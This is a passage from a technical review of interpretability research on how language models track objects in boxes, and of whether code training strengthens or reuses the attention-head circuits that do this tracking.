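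Even the models that gained most were unreliable. Code Llama 13B was right 61% of the time after one operation, 33% after two and 20% after four. Kim and colleagues suggest that code training may help more when the model is larger or the training is more extensive, since DeepSeek-Coder had four times as much further training as Code Llama 7B. With so few pairs, these factors are hard to separate from other differences between the model families.

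### What else changed besides code

The comparison makes sense only if each code-specialised model was trained from the general model it is paired with. DeepSeek trained the original DeepSeek-Coder series from scratch, but *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports that version 1.5 continued from the company's general 7-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues' appendix lists the base model of version 1.5, so this pair is a valid before-and-after comparison.

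The amount of training is a more serious problem, because every code-specialised model in the table had seen at least 500 billion more tokens than its parent, and none of the comparisons includes a general model trained on the same amount of extra prose. Source code also made up only 70% of the further training for DeepSeek-Coder 1.5. The rest included programming forums, text about mathematics, and ordinary Chinese and English, and came to about 600 billion tokens, more than all of Code Llama 7B's further training.

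*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that avoids part of this problem by replacing some of the training prose with Python instead of adding Python to it. On bAbI, a set of simple artificial questions, some of which require keeping track of people and objects, models trained only on filtered web text scored 0. The average score rose to 12.5 with the smallest share of Python and levelled off at about 23 to 25 with larger shares. The benefit was less clear with another collection of web text, probably because that collection already contained some code. These 4.2-billion-parameter models learned from prose and code together, so the experiment is evidence that code helps but can't show what happens when a model trains on code after prose.

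Some developers also changed the form of the training. Rozière and colleagues adapted Code Llama to longer inputs and trained most sizes of the model to fill in gaps. *CodeGemma* (2024) reports that Google used this fill-in-the-middle format for 80% of its model's training. Neither change can explain the largest gain in the table, because DeepSeek-Coder 1.5 was trained only on ordinary next-token prediction, with texts of up to about 4,000 tokens.

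Kim and colleagues also tested whether mathematics, another highly structured kind of text, has the same effect as code, and found no consistent benefit. The accuracy of Mistral 7B, a general model, on changed boxes fell from 28% to 20% after training on solutions to mathematics problems, while that of a version of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic rose only from 4% to 6%. Further training on mathematics raised accuracy from 45% to 48% for Code Llama 34B and from 38% to 41% for DeepSeek-Coder.

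This is weak evidence that code is special, because no model in the study trained on a comparable amount of mathematics without also training on code. Mistral's dataset was about a hundredth of the size of Code Llama's and consisted of question-answer pairs instead of running text. The models trained on large amounts of mathematics in an ordinary format had already trained on code, which might have given them much of any benefit from structured text.

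Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, helped all the general models but had mixed effects on the code-specialised ones. It raised Code Llama 70B from 59% to 65% on changed boxes, the best result in the study, but lowered DeepSeek-Coder from 38% to 34%. The smallest Llama 2 model rose from 6% to 25% with alignment tuning, but gained only 5 points from code training. Gemma also gained slightly more from alignment tuning than from code training. The small models therefore probably did poorly in part because they had trouble following the prompt, and training on code may have helped with that too. Better prompt-following is unlikely to fully explain the gain from code training in Llama 2 13B, which reached 40% with code training but only 24% with alignment tuning.

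### Tracking objects in ordinary stories

The boxes task uses numbered boxes and terse commands, which are unusual in prose. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the task is closer to running a program than to understanding a story. They wrote templates for short narratives about people tidying their rooms. In one story, Lila puts a postcard in a drawer, notices a letter there, moves the postcard to a box and then moves the letter to a bag. The question is where the letter is. The hardest stories have four objects and four places.

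Base models are poor at answering questions directly, so Drożdż and Heilbron also used a probability read-out. They gave each model two continuations of the story. In one, Lila later takes the letter out of the bag, and in the other she takes it out of the box, where it never was. The score of a continuation is

log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ),

where each p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the next token after everything before it. The model is right if the correct continuation has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

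Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people to read the same kind of stories, giving them 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to respond. After they excluded people who scored below 50%, the rest chose the right continuation 79% of the time. Accuracy fell from 89% for the simplest stories to 76% for the hardest ones that people saw. Accuracy depended on how many things people had to track, but it didn't differ significantly with how recently the story had mentioned the object.

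They then tested Pythia, a family of open models. Accuracy on the two-way choice rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. By contrast, the smallest model that clearly tracked entities in Kim and colleagues' study had 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of further training. OLMo 2, another open family, scored 88.5% with 1 billion parameters and generally improved with size, although the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 13-billion-parameter one. Two much larger general models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were almost perfect at every level.

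Models did about as well when the stories used nonsense words or unlikely pairings, such as "happiness" in a drawer, so they weren't relying on which objects usually go where. But probability scores can mislead in other ways. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that untrained models scored about 42% on another entity-tracking test, well above chance, because the scoring favoured answers of a certain length and word frequency. Those models fill in blanks instead of predicting the next word. The problem seems less serious here because the two continuations have much the same wording and the smallest Pythia model scored close to chance.

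### Two different questions

The human-level result doesn't mean that Pythia 410M would do well on the boxes task. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object is, while Kim and Schuster ask what a box contains. In all of Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories, the last sentence that describes where someone put the object gives its final location, so a model could answer from that sentence alone. This shortcut doesn't work for a question about Box 0, because the box may contain both objects from the opening description and objects added later, and some objects may have been removed.

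The scoring also differs. Choosing the more probable of two continuations is much easier than listing the exact contents of seven boxes. In Drożdż and Heilbron's results, instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models by up to 52 percentage points when they had to write the answer, but didn't improve it overall when they chose between continuations. The smallest model's accuracy at choosing fell from 88.5% to 78%. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at stating what they could already track, which may also be why alignment tuning helped Llama 2 7B so much with the boxes.

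The stories also can't show that models learn to track entities without code, because Pythia's training data, though mostly natural language, includes some code, as does OLMo 2's. Drożdż and Heilbron say they can't isolate its contribution. The same problem affects newer general models that can do the boxes task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to study texts with several operations because it performs well on them. Its performance shows that a model no longer has to specialise in code to track several changes, but not that it could learn to do so from prose alone.

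### Better tracking or better puzzle-solving

Code training might have improved entity tracking in general, in stories as well as in lists of commands. Or it might only have made models better at puzzles that resemble programs, with numbered containers, a series of commands and a rigid answer format.

Some of the gains fit the second explanation better. DeepSeek and the two smaller Llama 2 models improved by 19 to 25 points on boxes that no operation had touched, where the model only has to copy the opening description. Better tracking of changes can't explain that improvement. The success of alignment tuning with small models also favors the second explanation, as does the ability of much smaller general models to follow objects through a story.

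The largest Llama 2 model's improvement is harder to explain this way, because the model already copied the contents of untouched boxes almost perfectly and so had little trouble with the format. After code training, its accuracy rose from 72% to 77% for boxes with one operation, from 31% to 47% for three and from 22% to 41% for four. Better handling of the format alone should have helped about as much with one operation as with several, so this model seems to have become better at combining a series of changes. But programs also involve executing one command after another, so the improvement may not extend to stories that mention the changes in passing.

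Under either explanation, the machinery that code training added or improved also works on some English text, because the boxes task is written entirely in English. If tracking in general improved, code training must have changed how the model handles ordinary stories, either by strengthening the components that already did the tracking or by building new ones that prose also uses. If only puzzle-solving improved, the components for stories could be unchanged from the base model, and the model could be processing lists of English commands with machinery that developed for programs.

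A behavioural experiment could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could give Llama 2 and Code Llama the same natural stories and ask what each drawer or bag contains at the end, scoring answers by their probability so that format matters less. If Code Llama did better on those stories too, tracking in prose would have improved more broadly. Drożdż and Heilbron did not compare any general model with its code-specialised descendant.

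## The entity-tracking circuit before and after specialised training

To tell whether code training improved the components that already tracked objects or added new ones, researchers have to compare the components themselves before and after further training, because scores on the boxes task cannot distinguish the two. Prakash and colleagues made this comparison for a simplified boxes task, and theirs is still the closest published experiment to one that would settle the question for code, but their models had trained further on arithmetic or conversations, not on code.

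### A lookup task with seven boxes

Prakash and colleagues removed the operations from the boxes task. Nothing moves in their version, so it tests whether a model can look something up rather than follow changes. Each text describes seven boxes, one clause at a time ("The apple is in Box F"). Every box has a random letter and holds one object. The text ends with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes, such as "Box F contains the", and the model has to supply the next word.

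They also changed the word order of the description to put the object first. In Kim and Schuster's original, the description and the answer both have the form "Box F contains the apple", so a model can find the longest matching stretch of text and copy whatever comes next. The new word order prevents this shortcut.

The base model was Llama-7B, from Meta's first generation of Llama models, and the other three models are fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna trained on conversations that chatbot users had shared, and Goat and FLoat both trained on the same artificial arithmetic problems. Goat used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, while FLoat's training adjusted the original weights. Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time and Vicuna 67%, but arithmetic training raised accuracy to 82% in both Goat and FLoat. Guessing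 among the seven objects would give 14%.

### Four groups of heads

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues used path patching and worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a prompt and on a scrambled version with different objects, letters and question. They then replaced what one component passes to another with its value from the scrambled run, and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer:

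score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The most negative scores mark the most important connections. This search first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. In the example about Box F, the resulting circuit has four steps:

1. Five "structure readers" work at the first "F", in the description. They read mainly from their own clause, "The apple is in Box F".
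2. Twenty "position detectors" work at the second "F", in the question. They use what the structure readers left at the first "F" to represent the place of the apple in the list.
3. Seven "position transmitters" work at the last token, "the", and bring that position over from the second "F".
4. Forty "value fetchers" also work at the last token. They use the position to find "apple" in the description and copy it to the output.

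The search initially kept 90 heads, and the researchers dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. This total counts a head once for every group it belongs to, so the circuit contains 67 different heads. One head in layer 11, for example, belongs to three groups.

The groups' names come from a second set of experiments, which used the method Davies and colleagues had developed for variables in arithmetic. Suppose the model reads that the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and is asked about Box X. The researchers copied in values from another text, where the question was about the third box. If a group of heads carries the position, the answer should change from "document" to "cross", the third object in the model's own text. Similar tests checked whether heads carry the letter of the box or the object itself. All 40 value fetchers carry the object,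 while 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carry the position. The structure readers did not clearly carry any of the three, so their name is based only on where they attend.

Position here seems to mean a place in the list of pairs, much like Dai and colleagues' order signal. When the other text contained filler at the start or the end, copying the transmitters' values still gave the expected answer about 35% of the time. The rate fell to 25% when the text began with an additional box and object, and to 18% when it said that the object was *not* in the box, so the signal also depends on the stated relation between the box and the object. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model counts the pairs from the start of the text, but say that a full description will take more work. They also leave open how the signal relates to Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs.

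### The same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still use this circuit by keeping the same 72 heads in each model and replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
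| Goat | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. For FLoat, that is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less, so the result depends on which heads are kept. The old circuit survived fine-tuning and still accounts for most of the models' accuracy on the task.

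The original circuit accounts for less of the improvement. FLoat's accuracy is 16 points higher than Llama-7B's, but the circuit's 72 heads alone improved only from 66% to 72%. The remaining 10 points depend on heads outside the circuit. This split is rough, because disabling hundreds of heads can have side effects, and because all the feed-forward layers stayed on and may also have changed. The result fits strengthening better than plain reuse, since the original heads work better than before and other heads also contribute.

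The heads also kept their roles. When the researchers repeated the position and object tests on the same heads in the fine-tuned models, the position detectors and transmitters still carried positions and the value fetchers still carried objects. The value fetchers improved in all three models, by as much as 20% in Goat. The position heads performed about as well as before in Vicuna and Goat, and better in FLoat.

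### Copying values from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues then used cross-model patching to find which step of the circuit was responsible for the higher accuracy. They gave Llama-7B and Goat the same text and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the outputs of the same heads in Goat. They did this for each of the four groups, then repeated the experiment with FLoat.

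Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's performance to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters helped considerably, but less. The values from the fine-tuned models were evidently still in a format Llama-7B could use.

The value fetchers perform the last step of the circuit, and their output already contains the object they have found. Copying that output from Goat therefore gives Llama-7B something close to Goat's finished answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that this kind of patching finds where information takes effect while a model is running. The improvement may still originate elsewhere, for example in an earlier component that gives the value fetchers better information. *Weight Patching* looks for such sources by copying weights instead of internal values.

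The result for the position transmitters is more informative because Llama-7B still had to find the object with its own value fetchers. It did so more accurately when it received positions from a fine-tuned model, so its value fetchers could evidently use better information than they normally received. This suggests that at least part of the improvement came from earlier steps, and that those steps remained compatible with the base model's value fetchers.

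### Longer lists of heads

Prakash and colleagues also searched for the circuit from scratch in Goat and FLoat. In each model they found 175 heads, in the same four groups with the same roles, and these larger circuits recovered almost all of the models' accuracy. The number of value fetchers rose from 40 to 68, and the number of position detectors from 20 to 40. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit.

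However, part of the difference in size comes from the search method. Path patching ranks heads by importance but does not determine how many to include. The researchers started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each fine-tuned model, then pruned 18 from Llama-7B's set and 25 from each of the others. A search in Llama-7B that started with 200 heads might also have found a much larger circuit.

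There is some evidence that many of the heads fine-tuning supposedly added could already help with the task in the base model. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat's 175 heads in Llama-7B and disabled the rest, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, only 5 points below Goat's. Keeping only FLoat's circuit raised it to 69%. Other heads must have been interfering with the right answer, and part of what Goat learned may have been to reduce that interference. Tang and colleagues later saw a similar effect in Gemma 2 2B, where a circuit for reading the opening description of the boxes outperformed the full model.

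Another experiment suggests that the fine-tuned models also use machinery outside the known circuit. Disabling all 40 value fetchers in Llama-7B cut its accuracy from 66% to 19%, not far above chance. Disabling all 68 value fetchers in FLoat's own circuit cut its accuracy only to 51%, and disabling all those in Goat's circuit cut its accuracy to 41%. The fine-tuned models could evidently still retrieve many objects without the identified heads. The search may have missed some value fetchers, or backup heads may have taken over, as they did in the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The position detectors were much harder to replace. Disabling them cut Goat's accuracy to 6% and FLoat's to 19%.

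### From arithmetic to code

These results are only indirect evidence about code. Goat and FLoat learned arithmetic from a narrow set of artificial problems, whereas Code Llama trained on at least 500 billion tokens of mostly real programs. Brief fine-tuning gives a model much less opportunity to build new machinery. The experiment would also have missed any separate arithmetic components in Goat and FLoat, because it only tested for components that help with the box task.

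The better lookup did not carry over to the full boxes task either. Kim and colleagues tested Llama-7B and FLoat on the original version, which includes operations and uses the same word order in the description and the answer.

| Model | All boxes | Untouched boxes | Boxes with one or more operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 28.67% | 97.93% | 4.34% |
| FLoat | 27.55% | 89.33% | 5.85% |

FLoat gained about 1.5 points on changed boxes, where both models did worse than the random baseline, and lost almost 9 points on untouched ones. Kim and colleagues warn that their figures aren't comparable with those of Prakash and colleagues, who modified the task. Llama-7B gets 98% of the untouched boxes right in Kim and colleagues' version but only 66% in the modified one, probably because the matching word order in the former lets it copy.

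FLoat therefore became better at finding an object in a reworded description, but not much better at following changes. The larger gains from code training may have a different cause. An improved lookup circuit would help only if the model could also work out which operations affect the box and in what order.

### Measuring overlap between circuits

Prakash and colleagues describe the circuits of Goat and FLoat as approximately containing Llama-7B's. How similar that makes them depends on the measure. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit, while the Jaccard index divides it by the number of distinct components across both. If all 72 heads of the original circuit were among the 175 in the new one, the overlap coefficient would be 72/72 = 1, its maximum, but the Jaccard index would be 72/175 = 0.41.

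The real overlap is smaller, since only 54 of the 72 heads appear in the same group of Goat's circuit. The number is also 54 for FLoat. The combined list has 72 + 175 − 54 = 193 heads.

| Comparison | Shared heads | Overlap coefficient | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old circuit wholly inside the new one | 72 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Llama-7B and Goat, or Llama-7B and FLoat | 54 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

A Jaccard index of 0.28 is far higher than chance would produce. Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so random lists of 40 and 68 heads would share about three, while the value fetchers of Llama-7B and Goat share 27.

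Some of the missing heads may also have only changed category. Thirteen of Llama-7B's value fetchers are not among Goat's, but five of these are on Goat's list of position transmitters, which work at the same token. Goat's and FLoat's lists also differ, though both models were trained on the same problems. For example, the head that Prakash and colleagues use to illustrate Llama-7B's value fetchers is on Goat's list of value fetchers but not on FLoat's. It would be a mistake to attribute every such difference to training.

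Using lists of equal length avoids one of these problems, because neither list can then raise the overlap coefficient to 1 just by being longer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses equal-sized lists to study anchoring, the tendency of a number in a prompt to influence a later estimate. It finds that base models and their instruction-tuned versions share 64 to 66% of their most important connections, equivalent to a Jaccard index of about 0.48. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors share 66 to 71%, so instruction tuning changed the list only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

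### Shared heads in different tasks

Even a large overlap between a prose circuit and a code circuit might only mean that both tasks involve copying. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two English tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was the name task Wang and colleagues had studied, in which the model completes a sentence about two people with the right name. In the other, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the pencil's colour.

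Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two lists contained 32 distinct heads and shared 25 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.78. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and others copy a word from earlier in the text to the output. The main difference is in the heads that act between these two steps. The name task uses heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, while the colour task uses heads that gather information about the object in the question.

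Circuits for different tasks don't always share this much. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the name circuit. But a question about Box F and a line such as `print(f)` both require the model to find something and copy it. Any components they share might be general copying heads, so finding them wouldn't show that the model tracks variables and boxes in the same way.

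GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The heads that suppress the wrong name in the name task were also active here, but they suppressed all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, so the model already had components that could do the task but used them badly. Further training might sometimes improve a skill in the same way, by connecting existing heads to a new kind of input. Comparing the circuit's components before and after training could then show new entries even though the training had built no new components.

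### Different lists, same mechanism

A small overlap can be just as misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task so simple that there was little reason to expect more than one mechanism. The model reads a series of unrelated words, later sees the start of the series again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, including three for each frequency range in each model.

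Circuits for rare and common words differed only slightly more than circuits for the same kind of words. In the largest model, two extractions from the same frequency range had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for extractions from different ranges, so almost all the apparent difference came from the extraction process. In the smallest model, both figures were close to 0.8, so no single score counts as high or low for every model.

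Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections that all the frequency ranges shared, added those found in only one range, and measured the improvement. The added connections improved performance on other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on the range they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most ranges shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave similar results.

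The method can also detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the text or recalling a memorised pair, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits extracted for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

Besides comparing lists of heads, Prakash and colleagues ran each model's circuit in the other models. This is a test of the kind Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, and it is better evidence for a shared mechanism than an overlap of 54 heads. But the test was lenient, because it kept every feed-forward layer and all the outgoing connections of each listed head. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the connections from selected components, instead of only those they had identified, measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. The faithfulness of 0.88 in FLoat is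 therefore good evidence that the listed heads matter, but weaker evidence that they still pass information to each other in the same way.

### How many components to keep

Kumar and colleagues found that even the existence of a small circuit can depend on where the search stops. They tested whether a small group of components causes code models to prefer Python, comparing it with Rust, C# and PHP in five models, for 15 combinations. For each combination, they ranked the components by the effect of disabling them and kept the top ones. They then replaced those components' values on a Python prompt with their values on a prompt in the other language. They counted a circuit as specific if this shifted the model towards the other language more than the same replacement did in random sets of components of the same size.

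With a limit of 12 components, only 1 of the 15 combinations, Code Llama 7B with Rust, produced a specific circuit. With a limit of 40, that combination and 5 others did. A study would therefore have found the preference localised almost never or in many cases, depending on which limit it used.

Most of the components in the circuits Kumar and colleagues found were feed-forward layers, and few attention heads survived the final selection. The boxes circuit and the circuits for names and colours contain only attention heads because the researchers looked only for those. If code training mainly changed the feed-forward layers, this kind of search would miss the change. However, Kumar and colleagues studied a preference for one programming language over another and did not test the general models from which the code models came, so their results are a reason for caution about attention-only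 searches but give little evidence about reuse.

### Other kinds of further training

Fine-tuning doesn't always preserve a circuit as well as it did in the box-tracking task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes models that were trained only on mathematics, partly by reinforcement learning, and that reasoned at length before answering. Some attention heads that contributed almost nothing in the base model became critical after this training. The paper attributes the contrast with Prakash and colleagues' results to differences in both the subject and the method of training. Long written reasoning is also a newer behaviour for a base model than looking up an object, so there may have been less existing machinery to strengthen.

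Other comparisons lie between these two results. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning adds and removes connections mainly in the middle layers, while the early layers barely change. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies attention heads that make aligned models follow a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Similar heads in the base models already attended strongly to the hinted answer. But the researchers did not patch single heads in the base models, so the evidence from those models shows only where the heads attend.

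Circuits changed most in models that were given a new training objective. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two general models that developers had converted into diffusion models. Qwen2.5 had been converted into Dream, and Llama 2 into DiffuLLaMA. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text over several steps and can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas the original models predict the next token. For each model and task, Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effect. They also calculated the circuit's average depth, giving more weight to layers that contributed more.

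| Task | Jaccard index, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Average layer before → after | Jaccard index, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Giving a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

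The first two tasks require only the preceding text, which suits a next-token predictor. The other two require planning a calculation or using text on both sides of a gap, and for these the important components moved to much earlier layers. Kong and colleagues conclude that training preserves the old machinery if it still fits the task and reorganises it otherwise.

The name task also shows that a raw overlap score doesn't measure how much the shared connections matter. A Jaccard index of 0.193 means that Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 324 of each circuit's 1,000 connections. Disabling those reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%, so performance depended mostly on the shared connections. For the target-number task, the two models shared only about 16 connections.

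The overlap scores also don't always match the changes in depth. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, the circuit for filling a gap had a higher overlap than the one for choosing a name, yet it moved about 10 layers closer to the input. Many things besides the objective also changed, including the training data and the way the models produce their answers, so it isn't clear which change caused the reorganisation.

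Training on code is a much smaller change. A code-specialised model still predicts the next token, and looking up a variable's value depends on the preceding text, as the name task does. If the pattern Kong and colleagues found extends to code, the general model's lookup circuits should mostly survive.

### The comparison that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced the same circuit in a general model and in the code-specialised model made from it. Researchers have traced circuits in CodeLlama-13B, but not alongside the same circuits in Llama 2. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) examines a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a code-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, but the two belong to different families.

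*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest match. It compares the weights of attention heads before and after continued pretraining on code, mathematics, instructions and ordinary text, and finds that which heads matter depends on the subject. Undoing up to 60% of the changes to heads caused no measurable loss of quality, and returning the less important heads to their original state improved benchmark accuracy by up to 4%.

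Many of the changes that continued pretraining makes to attention heads are therefore unnecessary for the new skill. This result is equally consistent with the model adapting a limited number of existing heads and with it converting them into separate machinery for code. To distinguish these possibilities, Borodin and colleagues would have had to check whether the heads that matter for code also carry out tasks in prose.

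The methods for the missing comparison already exist, but Code Llama would not be well suited to it. The boxes circuit in Llama-7B works by passing on positions, and Code Llama's developers changed how the model represents token positions. If the position heads behaved differently, it would be hard to tell whether the training on code or the new position scheme was responsible. Version 1.5 of DeepSeek-Coder would be a better candidate because its training was more conventional and it gained the most on boxes whose contents had changed.

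Researchers could trace the lookup circuit in DeepSeek's general model, then test the same heads in DeepSeek-Coder on texts about boxes and on short programs. They would need to extract the circuit several times from each model to measure how much the list of heads varies by chance, and to include an unrelated task to measure how much any two circuits overlap. They could then use cross-model patching to test whether DeepSeek-Coder's position signals help the general model find the apple.

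## How models follow changes of state in stories and in running programs

The circuit in Llama-7B looks up an object that never moves. When objects do move, a model also has to work out which earlier statements still hold, as it does when a program gives a variable a new value. Tang and colleagues studied how the code-specialised CodeLlama-13B and two general models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, handle such changes in English. Their texts have up to 12 operations and use the reworded description that puts the object first ("The apple is in Box 0"). Nobody appears to have repeated the work on the same models with programs, so the evidence about programs comes mainly from another code-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

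### A running record or an answer assembled at the end

A model could update a representation of all the boxes after each operation. It could also wait until the question specifies a box, then collect only the operations relevant to that box.

Tang and colleagues tested this with probes on the last token of the prompt, such as "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which box, if any, each object was in. Another predicted only whether each object was in the box named at the end of the prompt. If a model keeps a running record, both sets should be accurate. In CodeLlama-13B, accuracy for objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3 for the first set, where guessing gives about 0.12, and came close to 0.9 for the second, where guessing gives about 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

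The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most objects in a text are not in the box in question and a probe can score well by usually predicting no. The probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they identified were actually there. Similar probes at the end of each operation did far worse, at 29% and 13%, so the model seems to work out a box's contents mainly after the question. However, these probes read one token at a time, so they could have missed a record spread over many tokens.

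CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B seem to gather the relevant operations in parallel. If they worked through the operations in order at the last token, one layer after another, the earlier contents of the box would be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence in either model.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with four instruction-tuned general models from the Gemma and Llama families. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and then the boxes swap contents. The models mostly resolve the swap at the end, by redirecting the search from Box R's original place in the opening description to Box S's and retrieving the object described there. Patching showed that the object still influences the answer directly from its place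 in that description, rather than through a representation of Box R updated at the swap to include the sock.

One group of heads in Gemma 2 9B does the redirecting. When Oh and Demberg copied this group's attention pattern from a text with the two boxes in the opposite order, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. Copying it from a text with different objects raised the new object's score by only 0.26, so these heads encode where to find the object, not which object it is. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads gave the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

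### Putting an object into a box

If Box 1 contains a peach and the text adds "Put the watch into Box 1", a model asked what the box contains should name both objects. Tang and colleagues traced one circuit in CodeLlama-13B for objects from the opening description and another for objects that arrive later. Both circuits consist of four groups of attention heads with the same roles as the groups in Llama-7B.

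| Role | Llama-7B, description | CodeLlama-13B, description | CodeLlama-13B, later arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 26 | 20 |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 45 | 37 |

The larger numbers are not evidence that code training added heads. CodeLlama-13B has 1,600 attention heads to Llama-7B's 1,024, and Tang and colleagues used a different rule to decide how many to keep. The heads also can't be matched one by one, because the models differ in size and Code Llama descends from Llama 2 rather than the first Llama. The comparison can only show that both models take the same steps in the same order. That similarity is partly due to the method, because Tang and colleagues followed the earlier search procedure and looked for groups of heads at the same points in the text.

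The two circuits within CodeLlama-13B are easier to compare. They share many value fetchers and position transmitters, but very few position detectors or structure readers. Tang and colleagues replaced one group of heads at a time in each circuit with the corresponding group from the other. The structure readers were the most interchangeable, even though the circuits share almost none of them. A single model can therefore use different heads for the same function in two kinds of English sentence.

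The circuits also share a format. The position transmitters pass on an object's place in the text along a limited set of directions in the residual stream. The directions Tang and colleagues identified for the peach worked equally well for the watch, and vice versa. Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, so this arrangement doesn't depend on specialising in code.

However, these circuits explain only how the model finds each object. CodeLlama-13B named a correct object first in 91% of these texts but gave the complete contents in only about 19%. It usually named only the peach or only the watch.

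### Removing an object

Removal is harder to trace because a correct answer leaves out the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 1" and checked how highly the model ranked "apple" as the next word. When the sentence was included, "apple" ranked lower relative to other objects if the question was about Box 1. It also dropped, though less, if the question was about a different box that had never contained the apple.

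This suggested that the model marks the object as gone from everywhere. To find the mark, Tang and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether an object was in a box, had left it, or had never been there. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes detected the removal at both "jar" and "2". The researchers then deleted the directions that the probes used at each token. Deleting them at "jar" often made the model include the jar in its answer again, while deleting them at "2" had no effect. The model thus had information about which box the jar had left, but its answer depended on a mark attached to the jar alone.

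Word order may be part of the reason. When the model processes "jar", it has not yet reached the box number in the instruction, so a tag at that token can't depend on it. This is an inference from how transformers work, and Tang and colleagues did not test a reordered instruction such as "From Box 2, remove the jar".

To move an object, the model combines the two operations, tagging the object as removed and adding it to the new box. In the standard boxes task, a global removal tag does little harm because each kind of object occurs only once. After the jar is removed from its box, no other box contains a jar, so a model that suppresses the word everywhere gives the right answer.

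### The hat in the wrong box

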